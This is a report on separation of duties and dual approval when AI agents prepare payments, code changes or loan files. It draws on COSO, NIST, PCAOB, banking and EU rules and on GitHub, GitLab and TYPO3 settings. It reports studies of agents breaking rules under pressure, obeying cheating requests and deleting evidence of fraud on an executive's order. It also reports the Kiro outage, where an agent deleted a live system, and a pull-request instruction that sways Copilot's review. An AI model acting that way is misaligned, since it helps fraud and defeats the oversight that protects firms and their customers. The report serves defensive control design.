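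A reviewer who can change the threshold can choose what to review. For the reconciliation agent, COSO requires several parties to approve a threshold change before it is made. It also requires a record of the evidence, sampling of postings afterwards and regular monitoring of the agent's behaviour.

COSO does not define a "party" in this example. A company could try to satisfy the wording with one person and one agent, but if that person also configured the agent, both approvals would depend on the same person. Requiring two people with separate access is a safer reading, because the rule is meant to stop one person from changing the agent's authority.

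### Conflicts that routing creates

An agent that assigns work can break a separation of duties without changing anybody's permissions. Suppose the usual approver of the pump payment is on holiday, and the agent looks for a manager who knows the supplier. It chooses the purchasing manager who added that supplier to the vendor file. The manager may have permission to approve payments, but should not approve this one because they added the supplier.

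COSO names the routing of work by AI agents as a source of hidden segregation conflicts. It recommends testing unusual cases, simulating changes before they take effect and requiring several parties to approve them. Companies should then audit where the agent sent work and count the conflicts. Checking a list of permissions may miss these conflicts, because some may appear only when someone follows a particular payment from start to finish.

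In COSO's example, an agent sent audit documents to a junior employee because of an incorrect entry in the "expertise" field. The person in charge of the process added a second check before the system could route high-risk documents. For the pump payment, software could also apply the item-by-item rule that Nash and Poland proposed by rejecting any approver who had already handled a conflicting step.

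### When management relies on an agent

Under COSO's working definition of reliance for controls over financial reporting, management relies on AI when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works in practice. COSO's two examples both involve an AI system that matches journal entries to supporting documents.

COSO classes it as reliance when the system makes the matches and management reviews and approves the posting using only the system's output. It classes it as non-reliance when the system suggests matches, but the control owner repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review and approval.

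Both arrangements produce a human approval, but only in the second does the control owner open the documents, where a wrong match would show.

When management relies on an AI system, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for other financial reporting controls. The company should keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and record how it dealt with exceptions. It should also keep enough evidence to show that the control was well designed and worked. COSO says evidence requirements may be proportionately lower when management doesn't rely on the system.

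The sample in the second example makes this distinction less clear. Suppose a control owner repeats 59 matches from a month with 2,000 entries and finds no errors. With a clean sample of that size, up to about 5 per cent of all the matches, or nearly 100, could still be wrong. The owner has independent evidence of the system's overall accuracy but still relies on the system for every entry outside the sample. A company that calls this non-reliance should be able to justify its sample size.

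### Sarbanes–Oxley and audit evidence

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Management has to use a recognised control framework, and most US companies use COSO's, so COSO's guidance has practical influence even though no law requires companies to follow it.

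The Act does not list the duties that companies must separate. The detailed rules for auditors come from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under its standard AS 2201, a smaller company with too few accounting staff to divide duties fully may use alternative controls. A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent still has to show that the new arrangement would prevent or detect a material error.

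AS 2201 ranks the main tests of a control by how much evidence they usually provide. Asking someone about the control provides the least and is never enough by itself. Observing the control, inspecting documents and re-performing the control each provide more than the one before. An agent's statement that it checked every invoice most resembles an answer to an auditor's question, so the auditor would need other evidence that the check took place.

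The auditor also has to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or test the controls over them. This includes an agent's action log when the auditor uses it as evidence. A printout of the log proves little if the agent could have edited it. Under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, information from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than information from inside it, so a bank statement is generally better evidence than the agent's report.

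AS 2201 doesn't fit AI agents well because it mainly describes controls that people or fixed programs perform. When a person performs a control, the auditor considers whether they have the authority and competence to do it. When a control is fully automated, the auditor can sometimes rely on an earlier test if the program has not changed and the controls over program changes work.

That shortcut makes sense for a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. But Jing's tests showed that an agent can answer the same case differently even when nobody has changed its configuration. Its vendor may also update the model. An auditor therefore has good reason to test the agent again instead of assuming that last year's result still holds.

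### NIST's controls for people and processes

NIST's catalogue gives each control a code and lets organisations fill in some of the details, such as which duties to separate or which commands need two approvals. It was written for computer systems in general, and the agent column below applies its controls to AI agents.

| Control | Requirement | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that need separating and set access rights to match | The agent's access must not combine those duties |
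| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two authorised individuals approve selected actions | An agent may propose the action but cannot supply either approval |
| AC-6(8), privilege levels | Selected software may not run with more privileges than its user | A clerk cannot use an agent to release a payment that the clerk could not release |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | The agent must not be able to rewrite its action log |
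| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, took an action | The record should link the agent's action to the person it acted for |

AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals", but its explanation also allows an organisation to divide functions among "individuals or roles", so an agent can work inside a separated role. The agent is still not independent of the person who uses it, because NIST's access rules describe software as a process acting on behalf of a user. If a clerk tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves the payment, the clerk has arguably carried out both steps.

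NIST's dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), is clearer because it requires approval from two authorised individuals. If an agent replaces the maker in an ordinary maker-checker system, only one human approval remains, which would not satisfy the control, so the organisation would need a second person to approve the action. NIST also recommends considering whether to rotate approvers to reduce collusion, and what risks delay would create where public safety requires an immediate response.

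NIST's standard sets of controls include separation of duties (AC-5) for systems where a failure would have moderate or high impact, but they leave out dual authorisation (AC-3(2)). An agency that wants two approvals for an AI agent's payments or deletions generally has to add that requirement itself.

The same issue arises with changes to the agent. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces an optional NIST control under which two qualified people approve and implement selected system changes. Both need enough expertise to tell whether a change matches what was approved. A second approver who cannot understand a change to a threshold or an access rule would not meet that standard.

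NIST says an organisation can protect the action log by storing it on a physically separate system, writing it to media that nobody can overwrite, or requiring two people to authorise its deletion. The organisation can also let only a limited group manage logging, because administrators may have an interest in changing a log that records their own actions. AC-5 similarly recommends that staff who administer access rights should not also administer audit functions.

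The catalogue allows automated review in some places. For example, when information leaves a secure system, the reviewer may be software separate from the software releasing the information. The record must identify the reviewer, and only approved software may perform the review. An AI checker could therefore perform a review under such a rule without counting as one of the two individuals in dual authorisation.

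NIST also sets a strict independence requirement for software that filters information between secure systems. If an organisation chooses to use redundant filters, they must have different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes, so two copies of one program would not qualify. The rule does not cover AI agents that check payments, but the same reasoning counts against treating two sessions of one model as independent reviewers.

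### NIST's work on agents in 2026

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible NIST project on agents inside organisations. The draft was open for comment until 2 April 2026. Its questions covered how to distinguish agents from people in access systems, connect an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, and keep logs that nobody can secretly change.

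A company needs answers to these questions to enforce separation of duties. If an access system cannot distinguish an employee from that employee's agent, it may record two approvals when only one person made a decision. But Booth and colleagues did not propose a separation-of-duties rule or decide whether an agent can be an approver.

NIST is also adapting its security catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust existing controls for a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one overlay for single agents and another for systems with several agents. Both were still proposals as of 20 October 2026. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with that term.

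### Banking rules

In its 1997 core principles, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, used the term "four-eyes principle" for separation of functions, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) calls for appropriate segregation of duties and says banks should not give staff conflicting responsibilities. One of its examples of such a conflict is a person who runs both the front and back offices of a trading business, as Leeson did.

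The Basel Committee cannot make law, so its principles take effect through national rules and supervision. In Germany, for example, the Banking Act imposes a binding duty to manage risk properly, and BaFin sets out its interpretation of that duty in MaRisk.

MaRisk, as amended in 2024, requires banks to give incompatible tasks to different employees. Banks must also separate trading from settlement and control, up to the level of the management board. For riskier loans, MaRisk generally requires two votes in favour, one from the business side and one from a unit independent of it.

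Under these rules, an agent can help prepare a loan file, but it is not an employee and cannot replace either of the two required human voters. A bank could meet the letter of the rules and still weaken the control if both voters read the same agent's credit analysis and neither looks at the borrower's accounts.

### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets the clearest requirement for human approvers. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may act on an identification only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

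"Natural person" legally means a human being, so neither an AI agent nor a company can fill this role. One of the two people may be the system's operator, according to a passage from the Act's introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two people may also work for different organisations. An employer who uses such a system may therefore need only one person besides the operator.

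Article 14(5) requires two people to separately check a biometric identification, with an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. It does not create a general four-eyes rule for AI. For example, it does not require two people to approve payments made by an agent that only pays supplier invoices.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

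The same regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that authorities use to describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine. The entry does not give agents authority to approve anything.

### Regulators' statements and firms' advice

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, raised concerns about AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. These included agents acting without human validation and approval, exceeding their intended authority and making decisions that are hard to trace. The report created no new legal requirements, but it suggested that firms consider where to require human oversight, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict their behaviour.

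Medicines regulators have proposed a firmer limit. A draft annex to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, published for consultation in July 2025, would keep generative AI and large language models out of critical applications, even with a human approver. Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical uses, a qualified person would have to make sure the output was suitable.

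Accounting firms and consultancies advise on applying these texts, but their advice is not itself regulation. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends setting the level of review, approval and segregation according to the risk of each use and how much its output influences decisions. Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026) says boards should reassess segregation of duties alongside access controls and Sarbanes–Oxley compliance.

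COSO describes its guidance as general information, and the evidence it calls for depends on the risk and on how much management relies on AI. EY uses stronger wording, describing the guidance as "requiring" real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgements. A company does not break the law simply by departing from COSO's guidance. But if it cannot produce evidence that an agent's work was checked, its auditor may conclude that a control required for reliable financial reporting does not work.

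## Which people to keep apart around an agent

A firm that requires two people for a payment has to choose which two. In an ordinary office, it can mostly choose them by what each person does with the payment. This is harder with an agent, because someone who never handles a payment can still decide where the money goes, for example by rewriting the agent's instructions.

### Six roles around one agent

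Three people matter besides the requester, the configurer and the approver. The credential owner holds the passwords and keys the agent uses to log in to the bank or the payment software. The log keeper runs the storage for the action log and can change or delete entries. The reviewer compares the records afterwards and follows up any differences.

One person can end up with several of these roles without anybody planning it. An employee who installs an agent may write its instructions, give it their own password and leave the log on their own computer. The table uses the £4,800 pump payment again to show what a dishonest person could do with the riskiest pairs of roles.

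| Roles that one person holds | What that person could do | Why it might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and approver | Ask the agent to pay a sham invoice and approve the payment | The log contains a request and an approval, as it should |
| Requester and configurer | Raise the approval threshold above £4,800, ask for the payment and lower the threshold again | No approver sees the payment, and the settings look normal afterwards |
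| Configurer and approver | Instruct the agent to favour a supplier that the person secretly owns, then approve its invoices | An honest requester asked for an ordinary purchase and got one |
| Configurer and reviewer | Instruct the agent to use a different bank account for the supplier | The same person compares the payments with the vendor file |
| Requester and keeper of the log | Ask the agent to pay a private account, then delete the request | The payment looks like the agent's own mistake |
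| Credential owner and approver | Log in as the agent, propose a payment and approve it | The log names the agent as the proposer |
| Credential owner and keeper of the log | Log in as the agent, make the payment and add entries for steps the agent never took | The log appears to show an agent that misread an invoice |
| Approver and keeper of the log | Approve a sham invoice and put a colleague's name on the approval | An auditor questions the wrong person |
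| Keeper of the log and reviewer | Delete entries, perhaps to protect a friend | Nobody else checks that the log is complete |

COSO's advice to keep configurers away from approving and reviewing covers only two of these pairs. The pairs that involve credentials deserve more attention than they usually get, because a thief who uses the agent's password can pass off a theft as the agent's mistake. When a payment is made with the agent's password instead of the cashier's, suspicion falls on the agent. Since agents are known to make mistakes, the firm may just correct the instructions and close the case. Giving the agent its own login, which no person uses, makes this harder.

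### One person and their agents count as one party

Someone could get around all of these separations by having an agent fill the second role. To prevent this, a firm can count a person, every agent that person directs or configures, and any further agents those agents start as one party.

An agent often counts as the same party as more than one person. If a clerk gives the payables agent its tasks and a technician sets it up, neither of them can act as the second person for its payments, so a third person has to approve them.

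The requester should review the agent's work but not count as the second approver. A requester who reads a proposal carefully can catch the agent's mistakes, but this review offers no protection if the requester wants to steal the money or has misunderstood what the firm owes.

A person's party should also include everything the agent can do, even if its instructions forbid it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether agents still follow a rule in their instructions when users pressure them. They set up 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant and told them about a regulation that favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. For an order of toner, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

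When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models always chose a certified supplier. A weaker version included only the facts that the regulation existed and that any fine would be small and was unlikely. When an employee then pleaded an urgent deadline, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9 per cent of the time. Adding an order to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The other 11 complied between 0 and 45 per cent of the time.

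Each of these percentages comes from at most 25 trials, and a firm could avoid the weak wording. But a requester can easily claim a deadline, and real deadlines are common. A spending limit that exists only in the agent's instructions therefore does little to separate the configurer from the requester. Okamoto and colleagues found that the agents mentioned the rule in 96 per cent of the 6,743 cases where they broke it, so a later reviewer could at least detect most violations by reading what the agent wrote.

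### Agents as accomplices

Counting an agent as a separate party would make more sense if the agent might refuse to join a fraud, as a person asked to help might.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how readily people ask machines to cheat and how readily machines obey. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Of those who reported the numbers themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The others had a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

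| How people instructed the program | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| They wrote down which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose a set of example reports to train it | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were more willing to cheat when they did not have to spell out the cheating. A manager who tells an agent to cut supplier costs by Friday, and does not ask how, is in much the same position as someone turning the dial.

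In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for AI models and for 975 other people to carry out. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. In a similar test about declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60 per cent of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such instructions across the two tests, although refusing cost them money. People asked the models for little or no more cheating than they asked of other people, so the main difference was in how often the agents complied.

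The accomplice argument is much weaker if agents agree to dishonest requests more often than people do. In Sandhu's voucher example, a thief needs two accomplices. If each colleague agrees 40 per cent of the time, both agree in 16 per cent of attempts. If agents hold both posts and each obeys 95 per cent of the time, the fraud succeeds in about 90 per cent of attempts. These figures are only illustrative. The participants in Köbis and colleagues' study were cheating for cents, while a real colleague would risk dismissal or prison. The study used models from 2024 or earlier and did not test collusion within a team. But a colleague who refuses may also report the thief, while a thief can usually reword a request to an agent and try again.

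*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested somewhat newer models in a scenario with much higher stakes. Each of the 16 models monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and could delete them. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive and was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete the employee's messages.

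The models obeyed in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of these they first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. Seven models obeyed every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. The instructions told every model to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits, so the test mainly shows how agents behave when the person who configures them is dishonest. That person may also be able to choose the model, and could pick one that obeys.

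On the other hand, Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than asking a colleague. A thief can ask a colleague in private but has to instruct an agent in a form that the log can capture. This evidence is useful only if the thief cannot delete it or tell the agent to delete it, which is a strong reason to keep the log away from requesters and configurers.

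### A test for hidden combinations

A firm can turn the counting rule into a test. The version here is an illustration, not an established standard. For each person *p*, the firm lists *D*(*p*), the duties that the person can perform directly. It includes any duty the person could acquire by changing a setting alone. It then adds the duties of every agent the person directs or configures:

*R*(*p*) = *D*(*p*) ∪ *D*(agent 1) ∪ *D*(agent 2) ∪ …

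The symbol ∪ combines the lists. The test flags anyone whose combined list *R*(*p*) contains two duties the firm wants to keep apart.

Suppose the manufacturer's payables agent sends payments, posts them to the ledger and can edit its own log. One manager gives it tasks, approves its payments and keeps the log. A technician set up the agent, chose the approval threshold and holds the agent's password, while a bookkeeper reconciles the bank statement. The first three rows of the table apply the test to this arrangement, and the rest apply it after the firm has divided the roles. The firm forbids combining any two of the four duties.

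| Arrangement | Person | Role | Duties within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | Manager | Requester, approver and keeper of the log | Authorising and recording directly; executing and recording through the agent | Flagged |
| One manager | Technician | Configurer and credential owner | Executing with the agent's password; authorising by raising the threshold; recording through the agent | Flagged |
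| One manager | Bookkeeper | Later reviewer | Verifying | Passes |
| Divided | Accounts clerk | Requester | Executing through the agent | Passes |
| Divided | Technician | Configurer and credential owner | Executing, directly or through the agent | Passes |
| Divided | Finance manager | Approver | Authorising | Passes |
| Divided | Finance director | Second signatory for changes to the threshold and access rights | Authorising | Passes |
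| Divided | Bookkeeper | Keeper of the ledger and the log | Recording | Passes |
| Divided | Financial controller | Later reviewer | Verifying | Passes |

In the first arrangement, the manager could have the agent pay a sham invoice and post it as a repair, then delete the request. The bookkeeper would find that the bank statement matched the ledger. The technician is the less obvious problem, because people rarely think that the person who installed the software can authorise payments.

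Separating the people alone would not have fixed this, because as long as the agent both sends and posts payments, everyone who directs it can control both duties through it. So in the divided arrangement, the firm has also taken the ledger and the log away from the agent and moved the threshold into the payment software. Changing the threshold or the agent's access rights now requires both the finance manager and the finance director.

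Once the technician no longer controls the threshold, the requester and the configurer can each affect only the execution duty. A short-staffed firm could therefore give both jobs to one person and manage with five people.

Suppose the firm later adds an AI checker that may approve payments under £500, and the same technician configures it. The technician can now execute payments through the payables agent and authorise them through the checker, so the arrangement fails the test. It would pass if the finance manager configured the checker instead.

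The hardest part is probably listing who directs an agent, because this may not appear on any list of permissions. If the payables agent takes requests in a shared chat channel, everyone in the channel can have it prepare a payment. The test would then flag the finance manager and the controller if they were members.

The test also cannot detect anything that permissions do not show, such as a friendship or pressure from a senior manager. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever it added an agent or gave one a new tool.

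### Approval rules on GitHub, GitLab and TYPO3

Some software already enforces parts of the counting rule. On the code-hosting service GitHub, the AI assistant Copilot can write a change and open a pull request, and many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge it. When Copilot finishes, it requests a review, usually from the developer who gave it the task. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, this developer's approval does not count toward the requirement, so another reviewer must approve.

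GitLab, a competing service, gets a similar result differently. According to GitLab's *Composite Identity*, the person who starts an agent remains the official author of its change, and by default authors cannot approve their own changes. If the agent's account were the author, the person who started the agent could approve the work. GitLab gives segregation of duties as a reason for preventing this.

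The GitLab rule has a gap when no person starts the agent, as might happen with a scheduled job. The agent's account is then the author, so the rule doesn't stop any human from approving the result. Under the counting rule, whoever set up the schedule should not approve it.

On GitHub, an AI review does not count as an approval unless an administrator allows it. By default, Copilot only leaves comments. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count as a colleague's would (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). They can also choose which files it may approve, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. The option is still in public preview.

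GitHub (2026) announced in August that automatic Copilot reviews now cover pull requests from Copilot's coding agent. GitHub's approval rules list no exception for these pull requests, so a project that turns on automatic reviews and requires one approval could apparently merge a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. The developer who requested the change might be the only person involved.

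The author of a change can also influence the reviewer. Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, which GitHub intends as a way for developers to test new instructions before merging them. A developer could therefore add a fault and an instruction to ignore such faults in the same pull request. The author would then be configuring the reviewer, so the two would count as one party. Administrators can probably prevent this by not allowing Copilot to approve changes to the instruction files. They should do the same for files that list a program's outside components, because Copilot does not review those files.

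The same problem arose with simpler automation. In 2022 someone could use GitHub Actions, a tool for running automated jobs, to give the required approval to a change that no other person had reviewed. GitHub (2022) added a setting to block such approvals, but still allowed them by default so that existing projects would keep working.

The software firm Netresearch makes an extension that runs AI agents inside TYPO3, a system for managing websites. In a demonstration, the person who started an agent's run was also able to approve its changes to the site. The record then showed "that somebody approved, without recording that anybody else looked", according to Netresearch's decision *ADR-172* (2026). Netresearch added a switch that prevents this but left it off by default, because self-approval is convenient on a site with a single operator. Each agent configuration has its own switch, so a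 site can require a second person for an agent that edits pages but not for one that only reads them.

With the switch on, even an administrator cannot approve a run they started, though anyone may reject their own run. But the software compares accounts, so it would not stop one person from starting a run with one login and approving it with another. When a service account (a login for software) starts the run, the software bars nobody from approving it. It also does not bar whoever configures it, and that person can presumably turn the switch off.

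### The outages at Amazon

Giving an agent all of its user's access can lead to outages, as press reports about Amazon from early 2026 show. According to The Decoder, which summarised a Financial Times investigation, the company's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a customer-facing system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. In this outage and another, the engineers did not need the second approval that AWS normally required. A senior employee quoted in Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

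Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the report of a second outage was entirely false. It also told The Stack that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

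Amazon's explanation is compatible with a failure to separate duties. Kiro asks its user for authorisation, but under the counting rule the engineer and Kiro are one party, so the prompt does not bring in a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. The review adds a second party only if the peer is another person who does not direct or configure the same agent.

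In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference. A senior executive wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

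Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

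A second approver might not have prevented that incident, because anyone who checked the engineer's plan against the same wiki would have concluded that it was correct.

### Teams of one or two people

A very small team cannot fill six roles, and strict rules can stop its work. GitLab's *Advise that Approvers cannot approve their own Merge Requests* contains a complaint from a project's only member, who had turned on required approvals and could not merge changes because nobody else could approve them. Netresearch warns that a site with no second qualified person will leave its agents' runs waiting. In that position it is better to turn the rule off than to create a second account to satisfy it, because the account would mislead an auditor just as a borrowed password does.

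An owner who works alone has little reason to steal from the firm. The main dangers are the agent's mistakes, an intruder who takes over the agent, and fraud by the owner against outsiders such as lenders or the tax authority. Requiring the owner to approve the agent's proposals helps catch its mistakes, especially if the owner checks each proposal against the invoice instead of the agent's summary.

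The owner can also limit losses by giving the agent a separate bank account with a daily limit that the bank enforces and only the owner can change. The most the firm can lose between reviews is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days between them. With a limit of £1,000, that is £30,000 if the owner reads the statement every 30 days and £7,000 if the owner reads it every week.

An outside accountant can take over some of the checking. The bank should send its statements directly to the accountant, who should choose which payments to examine. The log can go to an outside storage service that prevents anyone from deleting entries for a fixed period. This also protects the lender or the tax authority, because the owner cannot delete entries before an inspection.

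Two partners can approve each other's payments, but the counting rule limits this when one of them configures the payables agent. The other partner can still approve payments requested by the one who configured it. But if the other partner asks the agent for a payment, neither can be the independent approver, because one directed the agent and the other configured it. The simplest solution is for the partner who didn't configure the agent to enter those payments by hand and for the one who did to approve them.

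Limits and outside reviews cannot replace a colleague who knows the business and can refuse a payment before the money leaves. An accountant who sees £4,800 go to a pump supplier can match it to an invoice, but may not be able to tell that the pump never arrived. Two partners who agree to defraud a customer can also keep approving each other's payments, and the accountant may see nothing wrong. If a contract or regulation requires two approvers, a sole owner would have to find the second outside the firm, because none of these controls provides one.
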